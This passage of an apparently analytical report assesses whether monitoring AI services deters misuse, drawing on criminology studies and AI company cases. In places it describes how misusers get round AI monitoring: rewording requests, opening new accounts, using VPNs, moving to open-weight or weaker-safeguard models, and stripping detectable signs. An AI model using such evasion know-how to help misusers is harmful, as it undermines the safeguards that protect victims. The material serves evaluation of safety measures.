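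**Staggered rollout.** Suppose product A gets monitoring in January and product B in April. Misuse on A falls from 40 in March to 30 in April because its users are still learning about the monitoring. Misuse on B falls from 50 to 45 over the same period. If the analyst uses A as the comparison group, B's monitoring appears to have raised misuse by 5. Roth and colleagues call such comparisons "forbidden", and the standard regression includes them automatically when groups start at different times. Newer methods compare each group only with groups that don't have monitoring yet.

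The margin of error of 8 in the worked example treats each attempt as independent, but one fraud ring that joins a plan, or one jailbreak that spreads among its users, can change the whole plan's rate. Adding sessions to the millions already recorded doesn't fix this, because the analyst still has only two plans to compare. One remedy is to add more unmonitored plans, estimate an effect for each as if it had been monitored, and see how often that effect is at least as large as the monitored plan's. With one monitored plan and nine others, even the largest effect of the ten would occur by chance one time in ten.

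### Adverts against attacks for hire

Two studies of the same kind of police campaign show how much study design matters. Both concern "booters", websites that knock a target offline by flooding it with internet traffic, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Booter customers are a useful comparison for people who misuse chatbots because they also buy a cheap online service that does the technical work for them.

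In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) counted attacks using honeypots, which are decoy servers that look exploitable to booters. They fitted an interrupted time series to worldwide weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019. The model allowed for a steady upward trend and, because attacks rise in school holidays, for the month of the year and Easter. In five periods, the number of attacks differed noticeably from the pattern the model predicted.

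| Event just before or during the fall | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closed its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentenced a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police took down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentenced a creator of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
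| The FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

These figures are less certain than they look because Collier and colleagues added an intervention to the model wherever attacks dropped well below the trend, and only then looked for an event that matched. Their timeline lists 15 events, so some would have fallen near a drop by chance. Other sentencings in the same period had no such drop, and the researchers conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. The takedowns also removed the means of attack, so their measured effect combines any deterrence with something closer to incapacitation.

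The adverts are a better test of the effect of a message alone. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts telling young people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on UK targets with attacks on US targets, scaling both series to 100 in June 2016.

| Slope of the trend | UK | US |
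|---|---|---|
| 2017, before the adverts | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| During the adverts | −0.1 | 6.8 |

Attacks on the UK stopped growing, while growth in attacks on the US sped up. The two trends were not parallel beforehand, since attacks on the US were already growing faster, but that alone cannot explain the result. The UK slope would have been 4.7 if it had risen by the same amount as the US slope, and 4.1 if it had risen in the same proportion. Attacks on several other countries also kept growing until April 2018.

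Timing is a bigger problem. The man sentenced over vDOS was British, and his sentencing on 19 December 2017 came within days of the first adverts. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks on the UK fell by 20% for three weeks after the sentencing. A three-week dip cannot explain six months without growth, but it makes the starting point of the flat trend hard to interpret. A study with only one treated country cannot average out such coincidences.

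Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) studied more countries in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*. They evaluated campaigns that European police forces ran in 2021 and 2022, two in the Netherlands and one in each of five other countries. They took their outcome data from the same network of honeypots and their comparison groups from six European countries without campaigns. The ranges below are rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from their published standard errors.

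| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, first | 6% rise | 24% fall to 46% rise |
| Netherlands, second | 30% rise | 4% to 61% rise |
| Denmark | 27% fall | 52% fall to 12% rise |
| Finland | 14% rise | 41% fall to 121% rise |
| Norway | 7% fall | 53% fall to 81% rise |
| Portugal | 36% fall | 10% to 55% fall |
| Sweden | 3% rise | 31% fall to 55% rise |

Moneva and Leukfeldt reasonably conclude that the campaigns were not clearly effective. But the study is also far from showing that they failed, since six of the seven ranges include a fall of a fifth, which would be a large effect for an advert.

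Even the two significant results are doubtful. Each estimate compares one country with three or four others, and the usual standard errors can be badly wrong with so few countries. The researchers also dropped comparison countries whose earlier trends didn't match until no significant difference remained, and this kind of screening makes later confidence intervals unreliable. In Portugal, the overall estimate was a 36% fall, but the weekly estimates were mostly positive because the reference week had unusually few attacks.

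The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly measured different things. Collier and colleagues looked at whether attacks kept growing over six months. Moneva and Leukfeldt mainly estimated changes in the average level of attacks over about three or four months. In Collier and colleagues' worldwide model, attacks grew by about 1% a week. A campaign that stopped such growth completely would lower the average over its first 14 weeks by only about 7%, which none of the European comparisons could have detected. When Moneva and Leukfeldt inspected the trends by eye, they found growth stayed the same or slowed during the campaigns.

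The campaigns also differed. The NCA visited suspected users at home and ran workshops at around the same time, so its adverts may not have caused the whole effect. All of its adverts warned of the law, while some of the later ones appealed to fellow gamers instead. Both studies recorded where the victims were, not the attackers. In leaked data from one booter, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that is typical, adverts that prevented a fifth of Dutch users' attacks would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about a tenth.

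Collier and colleagues doubt that the British adverts worked through fear. Booter users widely believed that their attacks were harmless and practically legal, and the adverts contradicted this. In the terms of the randomised trials, the adverts gave information rather than a threat. A notice about AI monitoring might give fraudsters less new information, because they already know that fraud is a crime.

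### Police guards and stolen cars in Buenos Aires

On 18 July 1994, a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later, the Argentine government put police officers outside every Jewish and Muslim institution in the country, around the clock. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) uses this deployment to test whether police reduce car theft. Cities usually send police to places with a lot of crime, which can make police look useless or even harmful. These officers, however, were assigned to streets for a reason unrelated to car theft.

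They collected records of car thefts from April to December 1994 on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods. A protected institution stood on 37 of the blocks. Their regression had the form given above, with a term for each block and each month, and separate effects for blocks that were one block and two blocks away from a guard. Protected blocks had 0.081 fewer thefts a month than blocks more than two away, a 75% fall from the average of 0.108 on those blocks. They found no significant change on blocks one or two away.

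The design is unusually good at isolating deterrence. If the guards had worked by getting thieves arrested, theft should have fallen on all the blocks, because a thief in prison can't steal anywhere. Di Tella and Schargrodsky also tested other explanations. When they pretended the guards had arrived at the end of April, May or June, they found no significant effects. The police had banned parking in front of some institutions, but the ban covered at most 11% of the space on a protected block and could explain a fall of only about 0.012. If drivers had avoided these streets for fear of another bomb, the effect should have faded with the fear, but it didn't.

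But the estimate depends on very few crimes. A drop of 0.081 thefts per block each month, across 37 blocks and five months, comes to about 15 fewer stolen cars.

The result also depended on how the researchers counted thefts. Many victims gave the nearest corner as the location, and a corner touches four blocks. An earlier draft, *Using a Terrorist Attack to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2001), counted each of these thefts in full on every adjoining block. It found that thefts fell 59% on protected blocks but rose about 19% two blocks away, and it could not rule out a total effect of zero. The published version counted a quarter of each theft on each block, and the rise disappeared.

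Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, questioned whether the unprotected blocks were a valid comparison group. Thieves who saw a guard could move to a nearby unprotected block, and drivers who could no longer park on a protected street had to park elsewhere. The police may also have moved officers away from unprotected blocks, although Di Tella and Schargrodsky report that replacements came from other duties. In each case, theft would rise on the comparison blocks because of the guards, and a difference-in-differences analysis would mistake that rise for evidence that the guards reduced theft.

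The critics split the unprotected blocks into those within three blocks of a guard and those farther away. They then matched blocks in the same neighbourhood that had identical theft records before the attack.

| Change relative to far blocks, thefts per block per month | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Protected blocks | −0.014 | 0.017 |
| Near blocks | +0.061 | 0.019 |

In this analysis, the guards had no clear effect on car theft on the blocks where they stood, and theft on the near blocks rose by about 13 cars a month in total. Donohue and colleagues also found that one neighbourhood, Belgrano, accounted for most of the original result. It had more than half of the unprotected blocks but only a fifth of the protected ones.

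The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Exact matching kept only 21 protected blocks, and 15 of them were in groups with no recorded thefts before the attack. Theft can't fall below zero, so these blocks could not have shown a drop. In Belgrano, where there was more theft to prevent, the estimate was −0.087, almost the same as the original, but far too imprecise to be conclusive. In Oncé, the neighbourhood with nearly half of the matched protected blocks, the far group had only six blocks, so a few more or fewer thefts on those six would change the apparent rise near the guards.

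Donohue and colleagues don't claim to have proved that crime moved, and they say the data can't support firm conclusions. The original finding of deterrence is plausible, but the 75% figure isn't reliable. The dispute shows that a gap between two groups can open because misuse falls in one or because it rises in the other.

The same thing could happen on the two subscription plans. Suppose that without the new monitoring, misuse would have fallen to 41 on the monitored plan and 39 on the other. Monitoring deters 1 attempt and leads users to make 5 others on the unmonitored plan instead. The provider would see the same figures as in the first table, 35 and 44, and estimate that monitoring cut misuse by 11. It would actually have cut misuse by 6 on the monitored plan and by only 1 across both plans, from 80 to 79.

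A more distant comparison group reduces this risk but is usually less similar. Another plan at the same company has the same models and much the same users, who can switch in minutes. Large organisations with verified staff are harder to join, but their misuse may follow a different trend. An analyst can report results with both kinds of group, as Donohue and colleagues did. If the estimates differ a lot, the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

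### Changes in AI monitoring that could serve as tests

AI companies change their monitoring often enough to provide natural experiments, if they keep the right records. Each kind of change needs a different comparison group.

| Change | Comparison group | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A new classifier reaches customers in batches | Customers in later batches, on the same models | The company may start with its riskiest customers |
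| The company starts keeping logs it used to delete | Customers whose logs it already kept, on the same models | No conversations survive from before the change |
| The company reports more users to the police | Kinds of misuse that the new rule doesn't cover | The incident that prompted the rule also changes what people write |

Introducing a classifier to customers in batches is the most promising option, because customers still waiting for it show what would have happened without it. As in a randomised trial, the company should run one unchanged detector over both groups and count blocked attempts too. It should also record when customers learned of the classifier. If nobody told them, they can find out only from refusals or warnings, so any deterrent effect should start near zero and grow. This gradual growth biases the standard regression, so the analyst should compare each batch only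 with customers still waiting. If the company can choose the order of the batches by lot, it gets a randomised experiment with almost no extra work.

Changes to log retention are harder to use. A study of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would naturally compare the newly covered organisations with those whose conversations the company already kept. Anthropic has no earlier conversations from the newly covered organisations, so it would have to compare totals from its real-time filters. This would work only if it kept those totals for both groups and the filters stayed the same. Organisations that left because of the rule should stay in the analysis, with their departure recorded. If the rule newly covered only a few dozen organisations, the study has only a few dozen observations, however many sessions those organisations produced.

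New rules on reporting users to the police usually apply to everyone at once, so the basic design is an interrupted time series. OpenAI, which loosened its criteria for reporting users after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, could strengthen this design by comparing violent requests with requests for phishing messages on its own service. If the new criteria concern violence, phishing requests should be largely unaffected by them, but model launches and growth in users would affect both kinds of request. A fall in violent requests relative to phishing requests would then be some evidence of deterrence.

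A fall in violent requests would be weak evidence, though, if the study began in the weeks after the shooting. News of an attack can lead people to write about violence out of fear, anger or curiosity, and this would die down under any rule. OpenAI could check by looking at earlier attacks after which it made no new rule. If violent requests rose and fell just as quickly then, the new criteria probably contributed little to the fall after the shooting.

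## Checking whether misuse moved elsewhere

A provider that compares groups over time can estimate how much monitoring reduced misuse on its own service, but not what the deterred users did next. Some may have given up, while others may have taken the same requests to a rival or found another way to get help. Such displacement can cancel much of the benefit of monitoring without changing the provider's figures.

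### Where a deterred or banned user can go

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, lists five things offenders can change: the place, the time, the target, the tactic and the type of offence. A fraudster who loses a chatbot account might join another service, wait for the publicity to die down, target customers of a smaller bank, reword the request or switch to a different kind of fraud. The guide excludes cases in which a new offender replaces the old one, because displacement concerns what the same people do next. But new offenders harm victims too. If a fraud ring replaces a banned member with a recruit, a company that follows only the banned member will wrongly conclude that the fraud stopped.

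The table applies this to someone who wants prohibited help from an AI system.

| What the person does next | Data that could show it | What the data would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new account at the same company | A payment card, phone number or device shared with the old account | People who change all of these |
| Goes to another provider | Matches between the two companies' records, or panels of volunteers whose web visits researchers log | What the person asks the other provider for |
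| Runs an open-weight model | Forum posts, or computers that police seize | Nearly all private use |
| Disguises the requests | A second detector, or reviewers who read random sessions | Disguises that fool both |
| Carries on without AI | Police records and victims' reports | Whether the person had ever meant to use AI |
| Gives up | Interviews | People who won't talk, or who lie |

Only new accounts and disguised requests leave traces in the provider's own logs, so a provider that checks only those logs will miss other kinds of displacement.

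Tracking individuals is more reliable than comparing totals. After police closed a street marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, some people claimed that the trade had moved to another corner. Guerette reports that the market on that corner sold heroin, and that observers saw none of the marijuana dealers there. Similarly, a rise in fraud requests at one AI company just after a rival tightens its monitoring could be a coincidence.

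Two companies could track users who move from one to the other without sharing any conversations. Each would convert its users' phone numbers into codes, using the same secret key. Company A would send company B the codes of 1,000 people it had banned for fraud and 1,000 it had caught but only warned. Company B would report how many people in each group opened an account with it over the next 30 days. If 120 of the banned people and 30 of the warned people did, the bans apparently led about 9% of the banned people to open an account with B, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if company A chose at random whom to ban and whom to warn, since companies usually ban the more determined offenders.

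The 9% would also be a minimum for B, because some people would sign up with a new number. It would include people who moved to B whether or not they misused it. To count misuse, B would have to run its own detector over both groups and report the totals. Both companies would be sharing data about people no court has convicted, so they would need a legal basis for sharing it and a strict limit on any other use of the codes.

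### The displacement quotient

When researchers can't follow individuals, they use totals instead. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (Bowers and Johnson, 2003) introduced the standard measure, the weighted displacement quotient. It requires counts from before and after the change in three places: the monitored place (M), the place where misuse would most likely move (D), and a control that neither the monitoring nor the movement affects (C).

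quotient = (D after / C after − D before / C before) / (M after / C after − M before / C before)

The top line measures how the likely destination changed relative to the control, and the bottom line does the same for the monitored place.

| Misuse attempts per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored service | 200 | 140 |
| Likely destination | 300 | 330 |
| Control | 1,000 | 1,000 |

(0.33 − 0.30) / (0.14 − 0.20) = −0.5

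The monitored service lost 60 attempts and the destination gained 30, so about half of the missing attempts appear to have moved. A quotient of −1 would mean that all of them had moved. Dividing by the control allows for general trends. If attempts at the control had grown by 10%, to 1,100, we would have expected 330 at the destination even if none had moved, and the quotient would be zero.

A positive quotient means that misuse also fell at the destination, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Guerette explains that this might happen because offenders overestimate how far the enforcement reaches or decide that the reward is no longer worth the effort. Someone who reads that Anthropic reported a user to the police might well assume that every chatbot company does the same.

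Guerette's worked example comes from a neighbourhood of mostly rented homes in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 nearby, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The guide prints a quotient of 0.411, but these counts give 0.26. Both figures indicate that the benefit spread to the nearby area, though by the corrected figure the fall there was only about a quarter as large as in the target area.

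The quotient is easy to calculate but also easy to misuse, because it comes without a margin of error. If attempts in the invented example vary only by chance, the true change could be a fall of 20 to 100 on the monitored service, and anything from a fall of 26 to a rise of 86 at the destination. The data are therefore good evidence that misuse fell on the monitored service, but they are consistent with both no displacement and complete displacement. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, recommends the measure to practitioners provided they treat its results as only descriptive.

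The quotient is erratic when effects are small. If attempts on the monitored service fell from 200 to 198 while those at the destination rose from 300 to 303, the quotient would be −1.5, which would look alarming but reflect a combined change of only five attempts. If misuse rose in both places, the quotient would be positive and could be mistaken for a diffusion of benefits. The quotient is therefore worth calculating only after establishing that misuse fell on the monitored service.

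The error is larger when the control is contaminated, meaning that some of the misuse moved there too. Suppose all 60 missing attempts moved, 30 to the expected destination and 30 to the control. The control rises to 1,030 and the quotient becomes −0.32. An analyst would report that about a third of the misuse had moved when all of it had. AI users can switch services in minutes, so an uncontaminated control is hard to find. One option is the same pair of services in a country where the company didn't introduce the monitoring.

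Displaced misuse is harder to detect when the destination is large. Thirty extra attempts stand out a little against 300, but on a rival service with 30,000 attempts a month, chance alone would move the monthly count by several hundred and hide them. Cahill dealt with uncertainty about distance by drawing rings of 1,000 and 2,000 feet around each of several public housing sites under redevelopment. In Washington, DC, the different rings and periods consistently pointed to a diffusion of benefits. In Milwaukee the results were mixed, with some suggesting displacement. An analyst who had tried only one ring and one period there could have confidently reported either displacement or a diffusion of benefits.

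### Counting harm instead of attempts

A moved attempt may do more or less harm than the original one would have done. If the destination offers a weaker model, each moved attempt might do 60% as much harm:

net gain = fall × (1 − share moved × relative harm) = 60 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 42

The 30 moved attempts then do as much harm as 18 would have done on the monitored service. Monitoring has therefore prevented as much harm as 42 attempts on that service would have done, which is less than the 60 in the provider's records but more than the 30 we would get by simply counting attempts. Criminologists call displacement benign when it leaves people better off than before the intervention, and malign when it leaves them worse off.

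Monitoring can cause malign displacement if it drives people to a service with weaker safeguards. Suppose the monitored service blocks 60% of attempts and a rival blocks 20%. If monitoring prevents 60 attempts on the first service, it stops 24 that would have succeeded. But if 30 of those attempts move to the rival, 24 succeed there. Total attempts fall by 30, but the number of successes stays the same. If more than half of the 60 attempts had moved, monitoring would have done net harm.

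Moving can also leave people unmonitored. A user who switches to a model on a home computer can no longer trigger a warning, a ban or a police referral. A count of attempts doesn't include this loss of monitoring, which is greatest for the people a provider would most want to notice.

### How often crime moves

The evidence doesn't support the claim, which police have heard for decades, that crime prevented in one place will appear in another. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting, such as better locks or lighting. Many of the evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement, which gave 572 checks in total.

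| What offenders might change | Checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactic | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Guerette's guide concludes from the bottom row that diffusion is as likely as displacement, but the two balance only because of the checks for movement to other places. In the other 300 checks, 28% showed signs of displacement and 17% showed signs of diffusion. A user who rewords a request is changing tactics rather than moving to another place, so the overall average doesn't apply to one of the easiest ways to avoid monitoring.

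The percentages also measure how often crime appeared to move, not how much of it moved. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to estimate the amount, and in those, less crime moved to nearby areas on average than was prevented. But many of the 102 evaluations had weak designs, and the reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was consistent with displacement. Offenders who moved to another police force's area, or to an offence that victims rarely report, would not have appeared in the data.

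Guerette expects displacement to depend on motive, familiarity and opportunity. Career criminals, people with addictions and people who steal for money are the most likely to look for an alternative. If the local supermarket installs better security, a casual shoplifter probably won't travel to a distant one. Offenders also prefer places and methods they already know. Guerette cautions that researchers have barely tested these ideas. If they are right, people could easily move their misuse from a monitored chatbot to another one, because all chatbots work in much the same way and someone who can misuse one already has most of the skill needed to misuse another.

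The largest experiment on displacement, reported in *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019), found more of it than most earlier studies had. In 2016, the researchers worked with the city of Bogotá to randomise policing across 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. Police nearly doubled their patrol time on 756 segments for eight months, from 92 to 169 minutes a day. The city also improved services such as lighting and clean-up on 201 segments, some of which also got extra patrols. To measure displacement, the researchers compared untreated streets at different distances from the treated ones, including 77,848 segments outside the experiment but within 250 metres of a street in it.

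On the treated streets, the two measures together prevented only about 100 reported crimes, an estimate that was not statistically significant. Across the city, reported crime rose by about 800, or 2%. The 90% confidence interval for that rise includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy increased crime, but it does make a large benefit very unlikely. The journal version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), rules out a total reduction of more than 2%.

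Those figures imply about 900 extra crimes on nearby streets, or roughly one for every 87 street segments over eight months. An ordinary study could not detect an increase spread that thinly. The median study of intensive policing had fewer than 30 high-crime locations in each group, and Blattman and colleagues argue that even the combined results of earlier studies can't rule out large displacement. Reviews in which most studies found no displacement are therefore less reassuring. If people who leave one AI service scatter across dozens of others, the change at each will be too small to notice.

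Property crime accounted for the displacement. The researchers added the effects on treated and nearby streets and estimated 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones. Neither figure is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is. One explanation is that a thief who avoids a patrolled street still wants money, while a person whose anger passes may not attack anyone later. The evidence that serious violent crime fell is weaker than the evidence that property and violent crime responded differently, and the working paper gives the fall in homicides and sexual assaults as 5% in one passage and 1% in another.

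If the same pattern holds for AI, the planned misuse that monitoring should deter most, such as fraud, is also the most likely to move to another service when one becomes risky.

### When police closed attack-for-hire websites

Online markets offer a closer comparison than streets. The adverts against booters, the websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, tested only the effect of a message. Police have also closed booter sites, which, like a ban, removes the service rather than frightening its customers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines the largest such operation. In December 2022, police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023, they seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters.

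After the December seizures, 25 of the 48 booters returned under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. Most of the new addresses closely resembled the old ones. All 11 booters seized in May came back, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of the 11 had already returned once, so earlier enforcement had selected this group for persistence. A provider that repeatedly bans the same people should likewise expect committed offenders to make up a rising share of those who remain.

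The researchers hosted the police warning page that replaced the seized sites, which let them see where visitors went next. About a quarter of the 653,107 internet addresses that reached the page had tried more than one seized booter. Very few visitors used public proxies and none used Tor, so most were not sophisticated criminals, yet many knew of an alternative.

Attacks recovered within about six weeks, even though the sites that returned drew 80% to 90% less traffic than before. Someone who monitored only those sites would have judged the operation a success. The May seizures had no clear effect on attacks.

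| Source of attack counts | Fall after the December 2022 seizures | Change at Christmas 2021, with no seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 39% fall | 37% fall |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 43% fall | 24% rise, not significant |
| Netscout, a network security company (UDP attacks, the type most associated with booters) | 16% fall | 18% fall |
| Booters' own published totals | 13% fall | 9% fall, not significant |

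These percentages come from converting the published regression coefficients. Two of the four sources show nearly the same dip a year earlier, when police had seized nothing. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is an upper limit because it includes the effect of the holidays as well as the seizures, so the six-week benefit may have been smaller than it looks.

The recovery is also hard to trace to particular services. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that it came from a scattering of smaller ones. The two biggest booters survived both waves and accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, but they grew no faster than before. An analyst who looked for displacement only at those two would have found none. The data also don't prove that the same customers came back. New customers may have replaced them,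 or a small number of heavy users may have accounted for most of the attacks all along.

Police also tried to make customers afraid. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters to identify potential customers and teach them the legal consequences of buying attacks. The sites let people register, then showed them a warning about the police operation. They drew about 7,000 visits in two months. On a large hacking forum, users began to warn each other about police traps, and Vu and colleagues found that the belief that booters were legal or ignored by police had become much less common. Because customers can't tell which sites are fake, the traps could deter them from using any booter. But total attacks recovered, so the change in forum posts did not show that people had stopped buying attacks.

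### Evidence from AI companies

The simplest way for misuse to move is through a second account at the same company. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened one. In the letter, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would strengthen its system for catching returning users and prioritize the highest-risk offenders, but didn't disclose when the attacker opened the second account or what they used it for. The case therefore clearly shows that a ban failed to keep someone out, but not that the person resumed the same misuse.

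Counts of banned users who return are probably too low by an unknown amount. OpenAI could estimate the amount by banning test accounts run by its own staff and having the same staff sign up again. If the system caught 120 of 200 such returns, its sensitivity would be about 60%, and 300 detected returns among real users would imply about 500 in total. Real offenders probably take more care to avoid detection than staff do, in which case the true total would be higher than 500.

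OpenAI's change to its police referrals might reduce this sort of displacement. Its reviewers no longer expect a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before they treat the risk as imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Unlike a ban, a referral applies to the person, who can't escape it by opening another account. But the change could also lead more users to move to other companies if they come to see OpenAI as the one most likely to call the police. A study of the new criteria should therefore look for a rise in violent requests at other providers as well as a fall at OpenAI.

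Influence operations show how persistent organised users can be. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company banned. Both probably originated in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer its models, and both used VPNs to hide their location and get in. One group's internal report recommended keeping backup accounts on Facebook in case the platform closed the main ones. That advice concerned social media, not ChatGPT, but people who prepare replacements in advance lose little from a ban.

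Evidence that banned operators return is weaker. A social media account that posted the other group's material had also posted images from an operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2025. OpenAI judged this overlap insufficient to link the group to that operation. Shared images could mean that the same people came back, or that separate teams worked for the same client or copied each other.

The report also suggests that people may keep using a monitored service even when an alternative exists and appears in official plans. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasised Chinese open-weight models running on local computers. Both groups used ChatGPT anyway, and OpenAI doesn't know why. They may have preferred its writing, found it more convenient or thought that a ban would do them little harm.

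Anthropic's threat report describes clearer examples of movement between models. Zhipu switched to models that it thought had weaker safeguards, and the virology platform sent prompts to a more permissive model. These cases show that displacement happens, but not how often, because companies select which cases to publish.

The harm an open-weight model can do in place of a monitored one depends partly on how far behind it is. Suppose the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by seven months. That gap hardly matters for phishing messages, because models several years old could already write them well. The relative harm in the formula above would be close to 100%, not 60%. But someone who left a monitored service would have to wait to carry out cyberattacks that only the newest models can manage. If a closed model first gained such an ability in January and the gap stayed the same,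 an open-weight model would match it by about August. In such cases monitoring delays attacks, which gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses that the new model finds, but this benefit shrinks each month.

### When detection leads people to use AI more

Displacement can also take the form of heavier use by people who learn to avoid detection. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, prove that this is possible in a mathematical model. Their subject is software that detects AI-written text, such as a university might use, not the monitoring of misuse. Each writer in the model decides how much of the work to give to the AI and how much effort to spend removing signs of it, in order to maximise:

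utility = quality of the text − penalty if flagged − cost of the writer's own work − cost of removing the signs

A detector will probably make everyone use AI less, unless the telltale signs of AI, such as stock phrases, also make the writing worse. The invented figures below show how this works for a writer who gets a value of 0 without AI.

| | AI writes half | AI writes everything |
|---|---|---|
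| Benefit of the AI's work | 4 | 7 |
| Loss from stock phrases left in | −1 | −5 |
| Total without a detector | 3 | 2 |
| Cost of removing the phrases | −4 | −6 |
| Total with a detector, after removing the phrases | 0 | 1 |

Without a detector, the writer leaves the phrases in and gives the AI half of the work, for a total of 3. If the detector's penalty is greater than 2, removing the phrases becomes worthwhile. Having the AI write everything then adds 3 to the benefit and only 2 to the effort of cleaning up, so the detector doubles the writer's AI use, from half of the work to all of it, even though no flagged phrases remain.

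In the model, the signs of AI use that a detector looks for never increase once the detector is in use, whether or not people use AI less. The researchers found a matching pattern in the abstracts of scientific papers, where some words became much more common after chatbots appeared and then became less common. A drop in those words is therefore poor evidence that scientists stopped using AI.

Something similar could happen with misuse if most of the effort of avoiding monitoring comes at the start. A fraudster who has set up an untraceable account, or a model on a private computer, can write 100 scam messages with little more effort than ten. Suppose ten fraudsters each send ten requests, and monitoring persuades eight of them to stop. If the other two move to a private model and make 60 requests each, the total rises from 100 to 120. Nobody has shown that users of AI systems respond this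 way, and the proof covers only some writers under particular assumptions. Asking former users only whether they had moved would miss this effect, so researchers should also ask those who had moved how much they use AI now.

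## Judging deterrence claims about rare and severe misuse

Trials and comparisons over time can measure whether monitoring deters fraud because fraud is common. Safety cases mostly concern very rare misuse, such as an attempt to make a biological weapon. A provider may go years without a confirmed case, so it may have almost nothing to count even with a perfect detector and a well-matched comparison group.

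### Too few cases to count

Suppose researchers follow two equally large groups of users, one monitored and one not, and want the usual 80% power. If r is the number of attempts in the monitored group divided by the number in the comparison group, and the counts vary only by chance, the comparison group has to produce about:

attempts needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [2 × (1 − √r)²]

Researchers need about 46 attempts in the comparison group and 23 in the monitored group to detect a halving (r = 0.5). The last column below assumes two serious attempts a year in the comparison group.

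| Effect of monitoring | Attempts in comparison group | Attempts in monitored group | Length of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% fall | 46 | 23 | 23 years |
| 20% fall | 352 | 281 | 176 years |
| 9% fall | 1,848 | 1,681 | 924 years |

Even if monitoring stopped every attempt, researchers would need at least six attempts in the unmonitored group and none in the monitored group for the difference to be statistically significant. A split of five to none would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The provider would also have to leave half its users unmonitored for weapons work throughout the study, which it could not justify.

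Providers are more likely to point out that nothing has happened. Statisticians have a simple guide to how much that proves, the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no events, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an event in each trial is about 3/n. The limit is the value of p at which n uneventful trials would be a one-in-twenty coincidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers read 30,000 randomly chosen accounts and find no weapons project, as many as one account in 10,000 could still contain one. On a service with 10 million accounts, that is up to 1,000 projects. If reviewers would recognise only half of such projects, there could be up to 2,000.

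The rule also applies to periods of time. One year without an attack is compatible with a true rate of up to three a year. It is even weaker evidence of deterrence, because most years would have been quiet anyway. Suppose an attack would happen once a decade on average without monitoring, and someone thinks it equally likely that monitoring halves this rate or does nothing. A quiet year has a 95% chance if monitoring works and a 90% chance if it doesn't, so it should raise that person's confidence that monitoring works only from 50% to 51%. Reaching 80% would take about 28 quiet years. This assumes the person was right about the original rate, but a long quiet spell is also a reason to think that attacks were never that likely.

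### Measuring something else instead

Severe misuse provides few cases to study, so a provider might measure common misuse and assume that severe misuse responds in the same way. In the invented trial of bank impersonation, a threat to close the account cut the rate of repeat attempts from 27% to 24%, a relative drop of 11%. The provider might then assume that the same threat would deter 11% of would-be attackers.

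Even a fall in requests about weapons can be misleading, because most of the people who make them may have no plans to obtain a weapon. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, 990 out of curiosity and ten because they want one. If monitoring deters 30% of the curious people and none of the other ten, requests fall by 29.7%. The provider could mistake this fall for strong evidence that monitoring deters people who want weapons.

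Early steps towards an attack, such as probing the filters or buying a jailbreak, are also easier to count than attacks. A fall in probing has some value in itself because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, people who find jailbreaks may not intend harm but can share them with someone who does. But as a measure of how many attackers monitoring deters, probing has the same problem as the nerve agent requests.

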